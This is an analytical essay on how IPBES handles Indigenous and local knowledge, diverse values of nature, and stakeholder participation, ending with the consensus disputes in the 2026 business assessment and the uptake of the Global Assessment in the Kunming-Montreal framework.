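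This objection has fair replies. An assessment that accepted only first-hand testimony could cover a few dozen communities at most, whereas published studies cover thousands. Some of these studies are joint work. In Hungary and Romania, farmers and scientists together produced evidence on traditional meadow management that led to policies protecting the practice. The rule against primary research also applies to every other discipline in the assessment.

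A marine biologist reading a paper on plankton probably had the same training as its author and can judge its quality, but an assessment author reading about a people's fire rituals often can't. The people themselves may never see what the assessment author wrote. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Towards solving a key puzzle in the IPBES* (2017) had called for a move from studies "into" or "about" Indigenous knowledge to fair engagement with the people who hold it, a change the Global Assessment only partly made.

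Summarizing ILK can also strip it of context. Hill and colleagues warn that scientists have sometimes distilled ILK so far that it lost its original meaning and the community could no longer test and adapt it. A rule such as "do not fish here in spring" may depend on a story, a season, a family's authority and a list of exceptions. If a table of management practices lists it only as a "seasonal closure", an official may copy the closure elsewhere without the conditions it depends on.

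Every synthesis removes detail, including a synthesis of field experiments. To compensate, the 2017 rules called for authors to balance global figures with cases that show people's practices, world views, "voices and faces". Authors told the task force that case studies and graphics had worked well, but that art, songs and poems had been only slightly effective. Losing detail seems worthwhile when a figure like the 72 per cent gets local observations into a text that ministers read, but not when the finding is advice on what to do, because advice depends more on the circumstances.

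The Global Assessment did least to answer the objection about validation. The 2017 rules commit IPBES to respecting validation by the knowledge system a claim comes from. According to the rules, "many" such systems test their knowledge, which implies that some may not, or not on every subject. Hill and colleagues add that both science and ILK include practices that damage ecosystems. An author therefore needs some way to tell a well-tested claim from a rumour. When a claim came from a published study, authors in practice relied on the journal's reviewers, who had judged the anthropologist's methods but not the elders' claims. A workshop can do better because other knowledge holders are present and can say that a claim is wrong.

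IPBES could ask for a short record with each important claim, stating who holds the knowledge, how they checked it and whether others in the community dispute it. The community would still make the judgement, and readers would have something to examine. The record would also help defend ILK against sceptics who assume that "validated by its own standards" means that nobody checked.

### Who sets the terms

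Beck and Forsyth (2020), in *Who gets to imagine transformative change?*, argued that adding participants changes little if the framework stays the same. They cited the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment as a precedent, which, according to a critic who had worked on it, used local examples to illustrate a global framework rather than to rethink it. Beck and Forsyth accepted that IPBES had involved Indigenous peoples earlier and more critically, but found that these groups still had limited power to reshape its conceptual framework or its rules. They also warned that the label "Indigenous" can hide differences within a group.

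Their criticism fits the Global Assessment fairly well, since governments had fixed its questions without a dialogue with communities. IPBES improved on this in its next two assessments, both finished in 2022. Each had a dialogue with communities during scoping and three full workshops. But early consultation does not guarantee influence over the result. *Knowing And Unknowing Transformative Change* (2026) found that IPBES's later assessment of transformative change, meaning deep changes in how societies treat nature, had marginalised Indigenous and other alternative knowledge systems.

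Participants have judged IPBES less harshly than outside critics have. Sixteen members of Indigenous peoples and local communities answered the task force's survey. Their median rating was "good" for the treatment of ILK in assessments and "neither good nor bad" for their own participation in Plenary meetings. The sample was small, everyone in it had already worked with IPBES, and the task force was reviewing its own field of work, so the ratings probably overstate how well the platform did. Respondents also complained that they could not tell how authors had used their contributions, and that the ILK was so dispersed across chapters that it no longer formed a coherent account.

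Several of their suggestions would partly reverse the Global Assessment's design, including a dedicated ILK chapter in every assessment, as in the pollination report, and a whole assessment based solely on ILK. A separate chapter would restore the freedom that the pollination authors had over methods and recruitment. If the other chapters kept using ILK, IPBES would not have to lose what it had gained on trends. The main obstacle is that chapter teams already have too few authors who can do this work.

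The most recent proposals deal with how authors write the conclusions. In *Unpacking the task of synthesis when weaving knowledge systems for biodiversity assessments*, Tengö, Díaz-Reviriego and colleagues (2026) drew on their experience of three IPBES assessments and identified synthesis as probably the hardest of the five tasks. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *International biodiversity day* (2026), the diversity of knowledge often disappears at this stage, when authors reduce the material to a few key messages. SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* gives the example of the pollination assessment, whose ILK contributors had no part in producing the summary for policymakers.

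Tengö and colleagues want Indigenous peoples and local communities to share in governing the process, and they want assessments to publish majority and minority messages when participants disagree. Carmona, Wong Pérez and Nisi (2026) interviewed nine IPCC and IPBES authors for *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledge to transform IPCC assessments* and reached similar conclusions about early involvement and control over evidence. Minority messages would suit the caribou case because a minister could see that the hunters and biologists disagreed and why. But governments approve each line of a summary by consensus, and a government that had already cut the hunters' quota would have a strong reason to strike out their message.

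## The values assessment of 2022: many reasons why nature matters

Hunters and biologists may agree on the size of a caribou herd but disagree about why the herd matters. IPBES addressed such disagreements in its assessment of the diverse values and valuation of nature. Governments commissioned the assessment in Medellín, Colombia, in 2018 and considered the result in Bonn in July 2022, according to IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment of the diverse values and valuation of nature* (2022).

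As IPBES described the scope, governments wanted the authors to assess what different traditions of knowledge hold about nature's values, and the strengths and weaknesses of existing valuation methods, rather than what any particular forest or river is worth. Valuation here means deliberately using an agreed method to find out how nature matters to people. IPBES's *Systematic review of indigenous and local knowledge and philosophies* (2020) quotes the instructions for the second chapter, which called for case studies associated with ILK. But some authors told Athayde and colleagues that the scoping document mentioned Indigenous peoples and local communities mainly as groups whose values needed considering or who might benefit, and did not explain how they would take part.

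### Layers of value

"Value" can mean a principle, a priority or a measurement. Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in the assessment's *Summary for policymakers*, separated these meanings into layers:

- Worldviews are the ways in which people perceive and make sense of the world. An anthropocentric worldview puts people first. A biocentric or ecocentric one stresses the worth of living things or ecosystems themselves, as when a law recognises the rights of Mother Earth. A pluricentric one has no single centre and concentrates on relationships among people, other beings and natural processes. Each knowledge system is embedded in a worldview.
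- Broad values are life goals and moral principles, such as justice, prosperity or harmony with nature. A village that shares its catch equally in a bad year is acting on a broad value.
- Specific values are judgements about why nature matters in a particular situation. They are instrumental if nature is a means to an end, as a forest is to someone who sells timber. They are intrinsic if nature is an end in itself, as for someone who wants to save a deep-sea snail that nobody will ever use. Relational values concern meaningful relationships with nature, or with other people through nature. A farmer who tends an orchard because her grandmother planted it would not accept another orchard with the same yield.
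- Value indicators are measures and descriptions of nature's importance, such as hectares of habitat, dollars of income or an account of a ceremony.

The values assessment added four "life frames", which describe how people relate to nature, using a river as the example. People who live from nature value the river for the fish they eat. People who live with nature think the fish have a right to thrive regardless of what humans need. For those who live in nature, the river landscape is home and part of their identity. Those who live as nature regard the river as sacred or as family, a part of themselves. One person can hold several of these views, and the assessment did not rank them. Jasper Kenter, who had urged IPBES in 2018 to put people's values at the centre, had already used the first three frames.

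Economists already had their own classification, called Total Economic Value. *Toward a relational biodiversity economics* explains that it covers direct uses such as timber, indirect uses such as flood control, the option of future benefits, and the value people place on preserving nature for others. Economists usually express these values in money. IPBES's typology can include all of them, but a farmer's attachment to her grandmother's orchard fits less easily into Total Economic Value.

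### What the valuation studies measured

To find out how researchers value nature in practice, the authors identified about 79,000 studies, of which about 48,000 gave a mappable location. They drew a stratified random sample of those published between 2010 and 2020, covering every IPBES region, and selected the studies that considered how a decision might use the results. They read 1,163 of these in depth.

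The review found more than 50 valuation methods and grouped them by source of information. Researchers can observe nature, for instance by mapping habitats. They can ask people what matters to them, or watch what people do, such as by comparing house prices near a park and farther away. They can also combine several sources. Methods based on observing nature appeared in 68 per cent of the studies. Instrumental values appeared in 74 per cent, more often than relational or intrinsic ones, and fewer than 10 per cent of the studies dealt with more than one life frame.

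Few studies gave stakeholders much influence. Researchers involved them in some way in 44 per cent of studies, usually as sources of data. They consulted them on the findings in 2 per cent and involved them at every step in 1 per cent. Only 0.6 per cent of studies reported any measure to deal with unequal power within the valuation. A year later, Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse values of nature for sustainability*, wrote that 62 per cent of studies had no stakeholder participation, which would leave 38 per cent with some, not 44. By either figure, most studies of how nature matters to people did not involve those people.

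Fewer than 5 per cent of published valuation studies reported that anyone had used their results in a decision. This figure probably understates use, because researchers often publish before officials decide, and a ministry may rely on a consultant's report that never appears in a journal. But the share had not risen in three decades. Economic studies were not significantly more likely than others to report that their results had been used, which weakens the argument, made in the 2018 dispute, that politicians respond best to economic language.

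The review contains less about how Indigenous peoples and local communities carry out their own valuations, because academics have documented little of it. The summary for policymakers does describe patrols in which people check soil, pasture and wildlife on communal land before deciding where to migrate or how much to hunt. Some communities also consult ancestors or spiritual beings. Pascual and colleagues warned that describing these practices in western scientific terms can misrepresent them. *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence informing international environmental science–policy platforms*, a later study of the literature the assessment cited, raises the related concern that global bodies can reproduce the regional and intellectual biases of published science.

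### A dam on the river

The earlier example of the fishing people who regard their river as an ancestor can show what the typology adds to a decision. An energy ministry wants to build a hydroelectric dam upstream, and a conservation group opposes it.

| Layer | Energy ministry | Fishing people | Conservation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview | People come first | People, fish, river and ancestors depend on one another | Species and ecosystems matter in themselves |
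| Broad value | Prosperity | Harmony with the river | Stewardship |
| Specific values | Instrumental: electricity, irrigation, jobs | Relational: kinship with the river. Instrumental: food and income | Intrinsic: survival of a migratory fish |
| Indicators | Megawatts and dollars | Catches, and accounts of the first-catch ceremony | Fish reaching the spawning grounds |
| Life frame | From nature | From, in and as nature | With nature |

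The table shows that the fishers have instrumental values too, which makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between the economy and culture. According to the IPBES summary, decisions about dams often leave out both the livelihoods and the relationships of the people directly affected, who have less power than the dams' promoters. Even a purely economic study would be wrong if it counted the electricity but ignored the lost catch.

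Officials next ask which of these values they can weigh against each other. Suppose the dam would cost $400 million, produce electricity and irrigation worth $600 million, and destroy fishing and farming worth $50 million. These values are comparable because they share a unit, and the net gain is $150 million. Other values are compatible, meaning officials can consider them together even though their units differ. A map of the flooded fields, spawning grounds and burial sites might show that a dam ten kilometres upstream would spare most of them.

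The river's standing as an ancestor is neither comparable nor compatible with its other values. Pascual and colleagues call such values incommensurable. If the ministry leaves the ancestor out of its calculation, it treats the relationship as worthless, but if it enters a price, it treats the ancestor as something money can replace. Pascual and colleagues advise decision makers to consider these values in parallel, for example through respectful discussion with the people affected. Fewer than 1 per cent of the studies they reviewed had done this.

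Discussion might produce a better design or show that the city needs less power than the ministry thought. If it does neither, the ministry still has to build the dam or abandon it, and the typology has no rule for choosing. In their 2023 article, Pascual and colleagues wrote that incommensurability gives no value automatic priority. They wanted procedures that recognise neglected values and lead to "reasoned prioritization". Their model was the precautionary principle, which several countries have adopted for decisions whose consequences are largely unknown. They accepted that comparable principles for clashing values need further development.

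This restraint is defensible, because a formula for weighing megawatts against ancestors would need a common scale, and the fishers' objection is that no such scale exists. An assessment of evidence also cannot settle the political question of how much a country should sacrifice for either. The critic replies that a minister who receives a longer list of values and no rule for ranking them can still do what he already intended. The assessment acknowledges this danger and warns that powerful people can manipulate participatory processes.

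The values assessment ranked none of the life frames above the others, but it urged governments to reduce the dominance of market-based instrumental values, because decisions based on such a narrow set of values have helped to cause the loss of biodiversity. This advice doesn't specify how much weight a minister should give to other values. It doesn't settle disputes among environmentalists either. The summary describes several routes to sustainability, including a "green economy", "degrowth" and stricter nature protection, and concedes that no feasible agenda would resolve all the conflicts among them.

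Deciding who has the right to choose would help more than another valuation method. Pascual and colleagues suggest something similar when they call for changes to property rights and to the law on who, or what, can hold rights. If the dam legally required the fishers' consent, nobody would have to put a price on the ancestor. The country would instead have to decide whether one village may refuse a dam that would power a city's hospitals. That is also hard, but courts and parliaments know how to handle such questions.

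The paper's example is more encouraging. By 1993, Chilika Lagoon in India was in such poor condition that it was listed as a site of concern under the international treaty on wetlands. A dedicated authority took account of traditional fishers, aquaculture, farmers and conservationists. It monitored water flow and incomes, as well as religious sites and the relationship between fishers and Irrawaddy dolphins. Chilika came off the list in 2001. This is good evidence that managers can work with several kinds of value at once, but the restoration succeeded two decades before the typology existed. It was also an easier case than the dam, because a healthier lagoon benefits both fishers and dolphins.

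Larger studies also support including local values. Pascual and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 8,000 assessments from over 3,000 protected areas, which found that community involvement made management more effective. Places where communities are involved may have other advantages, such as secure land rights, that explain part of the effect. Still, the results give a government a practical reason to listen to the fishers even if it rejects their worldview.

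### What Indigenous authors wrote about taking part

Indigenous scholars and other holders of ILK had a larger presence in this assessment than in the Global Assessment. According to IPBES (2023), eighteen authors formed its ILK liaison group, and every chapter had guiding questions on ILK.

Community members had doubts about the concept of "values" from the start. *Report of the first ILK dialogue workshop for the IPBES values assessment* (Cariño, Figueroa et al., 2019) records two days of discussion in Paris that March. Participants explained that people who do not see themselves as separate from nature may find it hard to attach "values" to it, and may speak of respect, care or belonging instead. They found the life frames helpful but imperfect, partly because some aspects of spirituality did not fit, and they objected to putting Indigenous peoples in only one frame. They also wanted the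 authors to state clearly that the assessment rested on western paradigms.

The approved summary incorporates some of these points. It states that people can hold several frames at once and that the typology may not capture the values of every knowledge system. But "values" remained the organising concept, since governments had put the word in the assessment's title and a workshop could not change the title.

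In *Inclusion in Body and Mind*, Subramanian, Kelemen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the representation of a people's knowledge, which they call "mind", from active participation and the agency to bring one's own networks into the discussion, which they call "body". They drew partly on the personal reflections of an Indigenous scholar who had taken part. A chapter could represent the fishers' knowledge by accurately describing their kinship with their river, yet the fishers would have had no agency if none of them had chosen the topic, checked the wording or invited the elders who know the story best. The hypothetical herder who could only summarise journal articles did join an author team, but the herder's own knowledge was not represented.

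Subramanian and colleagues name shortages of money and people and a lack of culturally sensitive procedures as obstacles to fuller inclusion. Athayde and colleagues surveyed authors from different assessments and received 18 replies. Eight respondents had worked on the values assessment, and four of the 18 identified as Indigenous. Respondents reported that most chapter teams still had no member from an Indigenous people or local community. Those who did join had to follow the whole chapter and do the extra work on ILK. Working in English was a barrier for many contributing authors. In some chapters, other authors' ideas overrode those of Indigenous scholars, or Indigenous concepts were put in boxes, where they had less weight than the rest of the argument.

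Chapter 3, on valuation methods, had two scholars from Indigenous peoples or local communities, and respondents thought this helped it explore Indigenous and local perspectives in more depth. The summary's account of communal patrols and consultation with ancestors draws on this chapter. Huambachano, Nemogá Soto and Mwampamba (2025) wrote *Making room for meaningful inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge in global assessments* as members of the ILK team, a group of Indigenous scholars and ILK experts from the Global South. They think their experience shows the value of such teams, but they see room for improvement and want future assessments to actively involve Indigenous peoples and local communities.

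Future Earth's *Indigenous Inclusion in Science-Policy* (2023) reports that Kyle Whyte, an Indigenous philosopher, opened the 2023 IPBES Plenary by saying that Indigenous peoples and local communities must be able to "institute knowledge systems at IPBES". This goes beyond supplying input on request. In the values assessment, it could have meant letting communities decide whether to sort their relationships with nature into values at all.

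### A common language or a list of differences?

The typology came four years after the quarrel over ecosystem services and nature's contributions to people, and it arguably helped. It made room for the concerns of economists, ecologists and anthropologists without requiring any of them to give up their methods. Kenter, one of the sharper critics of IPBES's vocabulary in 2018, co-authored the 2023 article that presented the typology. *Why nature matters*, a literature review for the assessment, identified a core meaning for each of the three specific values that covers most uses of the term and still distinguishes it from the other two.

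The same review also found overlaps and unclear boundaries. The fishers' ceremony expresses a relationship, but it also helps to hold the village together, which makes it partly a means to an end. Even IPBES's authors have not used the terms consistently. The 2022 summary defines intrinsic values as independent of people as valuers, whereas the 2023 article describes them as values that people consider and express. The same issue led the drafters of the conceptual framework to leave intrinsic value out of their first diagram. An annex to the assessment, IPBES's *The role of the values of nature and valuation for addressing the biodiversity crisis* (2022), defends a common vocabulary "even if the precise interpretations may vary".

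Researchers who defended the concept of ecosystem services in the 2018 debate could also object that the typology's definitions settle the dispute against them. The summary associates ecosystem services with instrumental values, and the annex describes nature's contributions to people as going beyond them. Leon Braat and others had argued that research on ecosystem services already covered social and cultural values.

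Early use of the typology has given mixed results. *Balancing landscape values and tourism choices* (2025) applied it in a protected area, where researchers asked people to mark valued places on a map and answer open questions. Some local people gave little priority to relational values on the map but emphasised them in their own words, so the map alone would have misrepresented what mattered to them. The researchers concluded that the typology supports the study of diverse values but has to allow for vagueness and context, and that open questions are vital.

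The typology restored some coherence. The best evidence is the assessment's own review, which needed shared categories to show how heavily research favours instrumental values and how rarely it treats clashing values in parallel. Other researchers can now check a study or a policy for the same gaps. The typology did much less to help combine findings, which coherence also requires. A government can use it to see that its dam study left out the ancestor, but not to work out how much weight to give the ancestor.

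## Who may take part: stakeholder networks and the business assessment of 2026

Outsiders' influence on an IPBES report depends on the rules for nominating authors, reviewing drafts and attending the Plenary. IPBES applies most of these rules to "stakeholders". Global Issues' *Harnessing Science-Policy Collaboration* (2024) explains that the term covers individuals as well as organisations. A botanist, a bank and a village council therefore all qualify.

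### From the registry to the meeting hall

Suppose a cooperative of shea-nut gatherers in Ghana supplies a cosmetics company abroad and wants IPBES's report on business to cover how such companies treat the trees and people they depend on.

The cooperative would begin by joining the stakeholder registry, the first step listed on IPBES's *Stakeholders* page. More than 6,300 stakeholders had registered by 2016, according to *Stakeholder participation in IPBES*. Registered stakeholders receive official messages, but registration does not entitle them to attend meetings.

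The cooperative could then apply to two self-organised networks that IPBES recognises. The Open-Ended Network of IPBES Stakeholders (ONet), created in 2015, accepts individuals and organisations free of charge and has a subgroup for the social sciences and humanities. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IIFBES) brings together organisations of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Both networks draft joint statements for the Plenary and meet at the Stakeholder Day before each session, where participants hear about the agenda and coordinate their positions. One non-governmental organisation complained in 2019 that the secretariat largely set the agenda even for that day.

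The cooperative could review drafts, unpaid, though the authors would decide what to do with its comments. It could also nominate a member as an author, and the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel would decide whether to select her. Nominees of organisations can fill no more than a fifth of the places, so she might have a better chance if she asked Ghana's government to nominate her. IPBES can help with travel for an author from Ghana, but she would work unpaid unless an employer supported her.

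The cooperative would need observer status to attend the Plenary. The Bureau recommends applicants and the member governments admit them. Governments have still not agreed on a permanent admissions policy, so they use an interim procedure. Once admitted, an organisation does not have to reapply, but its delegates must register for each session with a letter of nomination. IPBES had 454 accredited organisations in 2019, and governments admitted 85 more observers at the Manchester session in February 2026.

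Observers may speak when the chair invites them, usually at the opening and closing. They cannot vote, and they cannot join or block a consensus. If the cooperative wanted to change a sentence, it would have to persuade a government delegation to propose the change, and all the other delegations would have to accept it.

Observers also need money to attend. At the opening in Manchester, the Indigenous forum complained about the lack of funding for Indigenous peoples to attend, and called such support "not charity, but an investment". Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments responded by urging those that nominate experts, and anyone else able to pay, to fund Indigenous peoples, local communities and young people. The request is not binding, and IPBES itself needed to raise another $2.5 million a year.

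*Stakeholder participation in IPBES* included a small 2019 survey of how members and observers saw these arrangements. Respondents rated IPBES's bodies on eleven qualities, such as inclusiveness and accountability, for a maximum score of 55. Members gave the Plenary 42.6 and observers gave it 31.9. The biggest gap was over resources, which observers rated much lower. Only 29 observer organisations completed the survey, so the scores are a rough guide at best. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, since members have a vote and observers do not.

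### Stakeholders and rights-holders

The cooperative and the cosmetics company are both stakeholders in IPBES's sense, as are a mining firm that wants to dig up a forest and an Indigenous people who live there. The main objection to calling Indigenous peoples stakeholders is that it puts them in the same category as the mining firm. A government may weigh a stakeholder's interest against other interests, but it should respect a rights-holder's claim even if the mine would be profitable.

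The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination and calls on states to consult them to obtain their free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. The Indigenous philosopher Kyle Whyte accordingly spoke of "stakeholders and rights holders" as two groups in an interview with Future Earth. At the close of the Manchester session, the Indigenous forum welcomed the recognition of its members as knowledge holders but denounced the failure to recognise their right to self-determination.

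IPBES partly accepts the distinction. Its ILK rules provide for consent when authors work with communities, but in the Plenary the Indigenous forum has the same status as any other observer. An Indigenous organisation that answered the 2019 survey complained that it had too little time to speak and lacked the rights of member states. Stronger rights in the Plenary could cover matters on which Indigenous peoples have a recognised claim, such as how a report uses their knowledge or describes their rights over land, without including a vote on whether a fish stock is shrinking.

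Some scholars object to the joint term "Indigenous peoples and local communities", and one government did too in Manchester. *IPBES 12 Highlights* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026), a set of daily reports for Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes a debate over whether free, prior and informed consent also applies to local communities. Some delegates thought it did, but one disagreed because the UN declaration gives distinct rights to Indigenous peoples. If governments owe the same consent to every rural community, they may come to treat it as ordinary consultation, and Indigenous peoples would lose a protection they fought for.

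Other delegates wanted to treat the two groups more alike. One proposed capitalising "local communities", as IPBES now does with "Indigenous Peoples". Another wanted to delete a passage about threats to Indigenous lands because it might imply that the lands of local communities were safe. There is also a reasonable case for the joint term, since the shea gatherers may know their trees as well as any Indigenous people know theirs, even if neither they nor their government consider them Indigenous.

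This argument concerns knowledge, whereas the objection concerns rights. IPBES could therefore keep the joint term when discussing what people know and name the groups separately when discussing what others owe them. Reviewers had commented on the term, and the business assessment kept it throughout, adding a footnote that cites IPBES's 2022 guidance.

### Who wrote the business assessment

The business and biodiversity assessment examines how companies affect nature, how they depend on it and how they can measure both. It was IPBES's first "fast-track" assessment and took a little more than two years instead of the usual four. Some participants thought the shorter schedule strained the experts and left member governments too little time to comment.

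The report involved 79 experts from 35 countries, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *IPBES report* (2026). Three of them led the work as co-chairs and twelve as coordinating lead authors. IPBES's *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment of the impact and dependence* (2026) lists their citizenship and, where it differs, the country where they work.

| UN region | By citizenship | By country of work |
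|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States and Australia | 8 | 10 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 2 | 2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 0 |

Two thirds of the leaders therefore worked in one of the five regions. The difference between the columns illustrates Beck and Forsyth's point that IPBES has tended to treat participation as a matter of how many people come from each region, and so may mistake a researcher's citizenship for expertise on a region. The list does not give the authors' gender or discipline.

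The imbalance may have affected the report's content. Ghana, speaking for the African Group, said that the examples and policy options did not reflect the realities of African businesses, and lamented the lack of African experts. According to the summary, there is less evidence on how businesses depend on nature in Africa and Oceania than in Europe, the Americas and Asia. More African authors might have known of reports and cases that the others missed, though they could not have made up for studies that nobody had done.

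IPBES's midterm review, presented in Manchester, also found "participation imbalances". According to Bansard and colleagues, the executive secretary, Luthando Dziba, replied that member states and regions shared responsibility for balance on the Panel. His reply was reasonable, because the secretariat cannot appoint a Panel member whom no government has nominated.

Private-sector representatives attended the Stakeholder Day, and businesses were part of the report's main audience. The people who led the writing also included at least one from a financial firm. The publication record (IPBES, 2026) lists Robeco Switzerland, part of an asset management group, among the authors' institutions, which are otherwise mostly universities and research bodies.

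An asset manager's interest is less direct than that of the pesticide makers whose employees worked on the pollination assessment, because the business assessment did not judge whether any firm's product was safe. But it did cover which measurement methods IPBES considers suitable for investors' portfolios, and investors have a stake in that. There is little sign that this made the report less critical of business. The approved summary states that businesses and trade associations lobby for harmful subsidies, and that many claims of positive effects on nature really describe smaller negative effects.

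Indigenous representatives had to rely more on allies. Gibran Oliveira, who attended as a delegate of the research network Future Earth, recalls in *Bridging Knowledge and Action* (Oliveira and Baltazar) that he worked with the Indigenous forum and Brazil's delegation to get references to Indigenous peoples and local communities into the key messages. This is a participant's account of his own success, and the draft already had a message on Indigenous and local knowledge. But the negotiators did add such references. For example, a passage on data about "local values" now also covers these groups' knowledge, rights and interests.

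### What changed in Manchester

More than 1,680 people registered to attend in person and 168 to follow online. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026) reports that more than 150 governments approved the summary, which matches IPBES's whole membership. But by the Friday, two days before the summary was approved without a vote, the Plenary had accepted the credentials of 99 members attending in person. Governments that could not send anyone had no practical chance to object.

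Language was another barrier. The Democratic Republic of the Congo protested that a working group had held an evening session only in English. The chair answered that the rules on languages applied only to the Plenary, although delegates negotiated the text in the working group. When governments approved the summary, only its key messages were available in all official UN languages.

The longest arguments about Indigenous peoples concerned consent. The draft of key message 8 included a statement that Indigenous peoples and local communities have no obligation to share their knowledge, and several delegations wanted to add a reference to free, prior and informed consent. After delegates failed to agree, the authors wrote a new paragraph. The approved version mentions consent but adds "in accordance with national legislation" and omits the statement about sharing knowledge.

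The dispute resumed over background message B11, on what companies should do where they operate. Some delegates wanted the text to say that businesses "must respect" consent or "are required to seek" it. Others found this too prescriptive and preferred "can seek", according to Bansard and colleagues. The assessment's authors settled on "should recognise and respect". A third passage, in message B4, had mentioned consent in connection with "all stakeholders". A delegate asked for it to name only Indigenous peoples and local communities, and the approved text does so.

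| Passage | What it says about consent | Does national law limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key message 8 | Companies' due diligence involves it | Yes |
| Background message B4 | Decision-making should respect it | The text sets no such limit |
| Background message B11 | Businesses should recognise and respect it | Unclear, because the limit may apply only to "their respective rights" |

A mining company could draw different conclusions from the three passages. If the host country's law does not require consent, key message 8 gives the company little reason to seek it, but B4 does give it a reason. The word "respective" in B11 also lets readers assume that Indigenous peoples and local communities have different rights, but B11 does not specify the differences. This wording allowed the meeting to approve the text, but it does not settle who is entitled to consent.

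Governments fought just as hard over subsidies. The draft gave figures for harmful public subsidies to particular sectors, including agriculture and fossil fuels. Some delegations wanted to delete these figures and others insisted on keeping them. The approved summary gives a global total of about $2.4 trillion for 2023 but no figures by sector. It mentions only "considerable differences" between sectors, with a footnote directing readers to the full report and a UNEP publication.

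Some additions widened the range of ideas. One delegation asked for a list of alternatives to conventional economic growth. The authors kept it out of the key messages, but a background message now mentions the circular economy, "degrowth" and "decoupling", among others. Supporters of decoupling hope that economies can keep growing while doing less environmental damage, whereas supporters of degrowth generally want rich economies to produce and consume less. The summary lists both as ways to measure or organise economic welfare and does not mention that they conflict.

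Delegates reached a similar compromise on citizen science, in which members of the public help collect data. One delegation objected to the term because, in its view, science requires a certain level of education and skill. The approved text refers to "citizen-based approaches, in some countries recognized as citizen science".

The authors could still refuse additions that their chapters did not support. For example, they accepted a reference to women and girls in a sentence about small producers but rejected one in a sentence about education programmes. They had less control over length. The draft that governments received was around 14,000 words, well over the agreed limit of 8,500, and the authors said that responding to governments' comments had made it longer.

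### Diversity and the rule of consensus

In *Participation and inclusiveness in the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*, Díaz-Reviriego, Turnhout and Beck (2019) argued that IPBES has a central paradox. It asks for diverse experts, stakeholders and kinds of knowledge, but it aims for consensus in both its decisions and its assessments. This aim affects which differences can appear in the result. They concluded that IPBES should make more room in its procedures for pluralism, open disagreement and perspectives that cannot be judged by a common standard.

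When everyone must accept a text, broader participation may be harder for readers to see in it. As more kinds of people take part, they are likely to disagree about more things, and each disagreement has to end in a deletion, a vaguer sentence or a list that includes everyone's preferred term.

The business assessment offers good evidence for this. Its passages on consent became vaguer, and its list of economic alternatives hides a dispute. But consensus does not explain every rejected idea. The authors declined a delegate's proposal to call the choice of biodiversity metrics "non-neutral" in one message because they thought another message already made the point.

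The subsidy dispute suggests a limit to the argument. The governments disagreed about whether to publish figures that would embarrass particular industries, and nobody needed a different knowledge system to understand those figures. A panel made up entirely of economists would have had the same dispute. Bansard and colleagues reported that one observer worried about the "IPCC-ification of IPBES", meaning that its negotiations were becoming as heated as those of the climate panel. The IPCC has put much less emphasis on plural knowledge, so this kind of conflict must have other causes as well.

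Consensus can also protect a minority that has a government's support. Bolivia got Mother Earth into the conceptual framework because it could have blocked a version without it. In Manchester, the Indigenous forum could work through Brazil, and supporters of consent could reject a text without it. Under majority voting, a larger group of governments could have outvoted them. The forum would still have had no vote, because only states are members.

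IPBES therefore has two separate problems. Consensus tends to hide disagreement among those who decide, and the membership rules determine whose disagreement counts. Replacing consensus with voting would address only the first problem, and might leave Indigenous peoples with less influence than they have now.

### Recording disagreement

A more promising remedy is to keep consensus but publish the disagreements that remain. IPBES already does this on a small scale for complaints about procedure. The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked for the meeting's report to include its complaint about English-only sessions. The draft report left it out, the delegation protested again, and the chair promised an update. The summary for policymakers has no equivalent place for objections to its content. Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the Indigenous forum's complaint about self-determination, but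 a company that downloads the summary will not see it there.

IPBES could add a short annex on the passages that took longest to settle. On consent, it might explain that some governments wanted an obligation, others only an option, and one thought the right belonged to Indigenous peoples alone. The Indigenous forum could add a paragraph of its own. A company's lawyer would then know that the vague wording came from a political dispute, not a lack of evidence. Even the detailed daily reports on the working groups usually refer to "one Member" or "some delegations", so outsiders cannot tell which governments held which view.

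The main risk is that governments would use the annex to escape findings they dislike. Consensus is valuable partly because no government present can easily claim later that it never accepted the text. If every delegation could have attached a reservation, those that opposed the sector figures might also have attached one to the $2.4 trillion figure. Delegates might also try less hard to agree if they knew they could register an objection instead.

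Strict limits would reduce this risk. Governments could record differences over rights, values and policy, but could challenge a factual finding only by citing evidence from the chapters. This approach is narrower than the minority messages that Tengö and colleagues proposed for when knowledge holders disagree about the evidence. Those messages belong in the chapters first, where authors can set out both accounts before governments edit the summary.

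The Plenary would have to agree to any change in the summary's format, and governments that benefit from vague wording could block it. The Indigenous forum could publish its own commentary without permission on the day a summary comes out, but it would need people in the room throughout the negotiations and the money to send them.

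## How governments and treaties have treated IPBES's findings

Governments can approve an IPBES summary without promising to act on it. IPBES may inform policy but not prescribe it, so its authority depends on what ministries and treaty bodies do with its reports. The 2019 Global Assessment is the best case to follow because the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed new global targets on the same subject three years later.

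### From the Global Assessment to the Kunming-Montreal framework

In *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025) credit heavy media coverage with bringing the Global Assessment to ministries' attention. They add that the assessment's account of what drives the loss of nature informed the Kunming-Montreal framework and the European Union's biodiversity strategy.

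In the background section of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity present the framework as a response to the Global Assessment and other scientific documents, and quote the estimate that around a million species already face extinction. The first eight of the framework's 23 targets deal with threats to biodiversity and cover all five direct drivers that the assessment ranked by global effect: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of organisms, climate change, pollution and invasive species.

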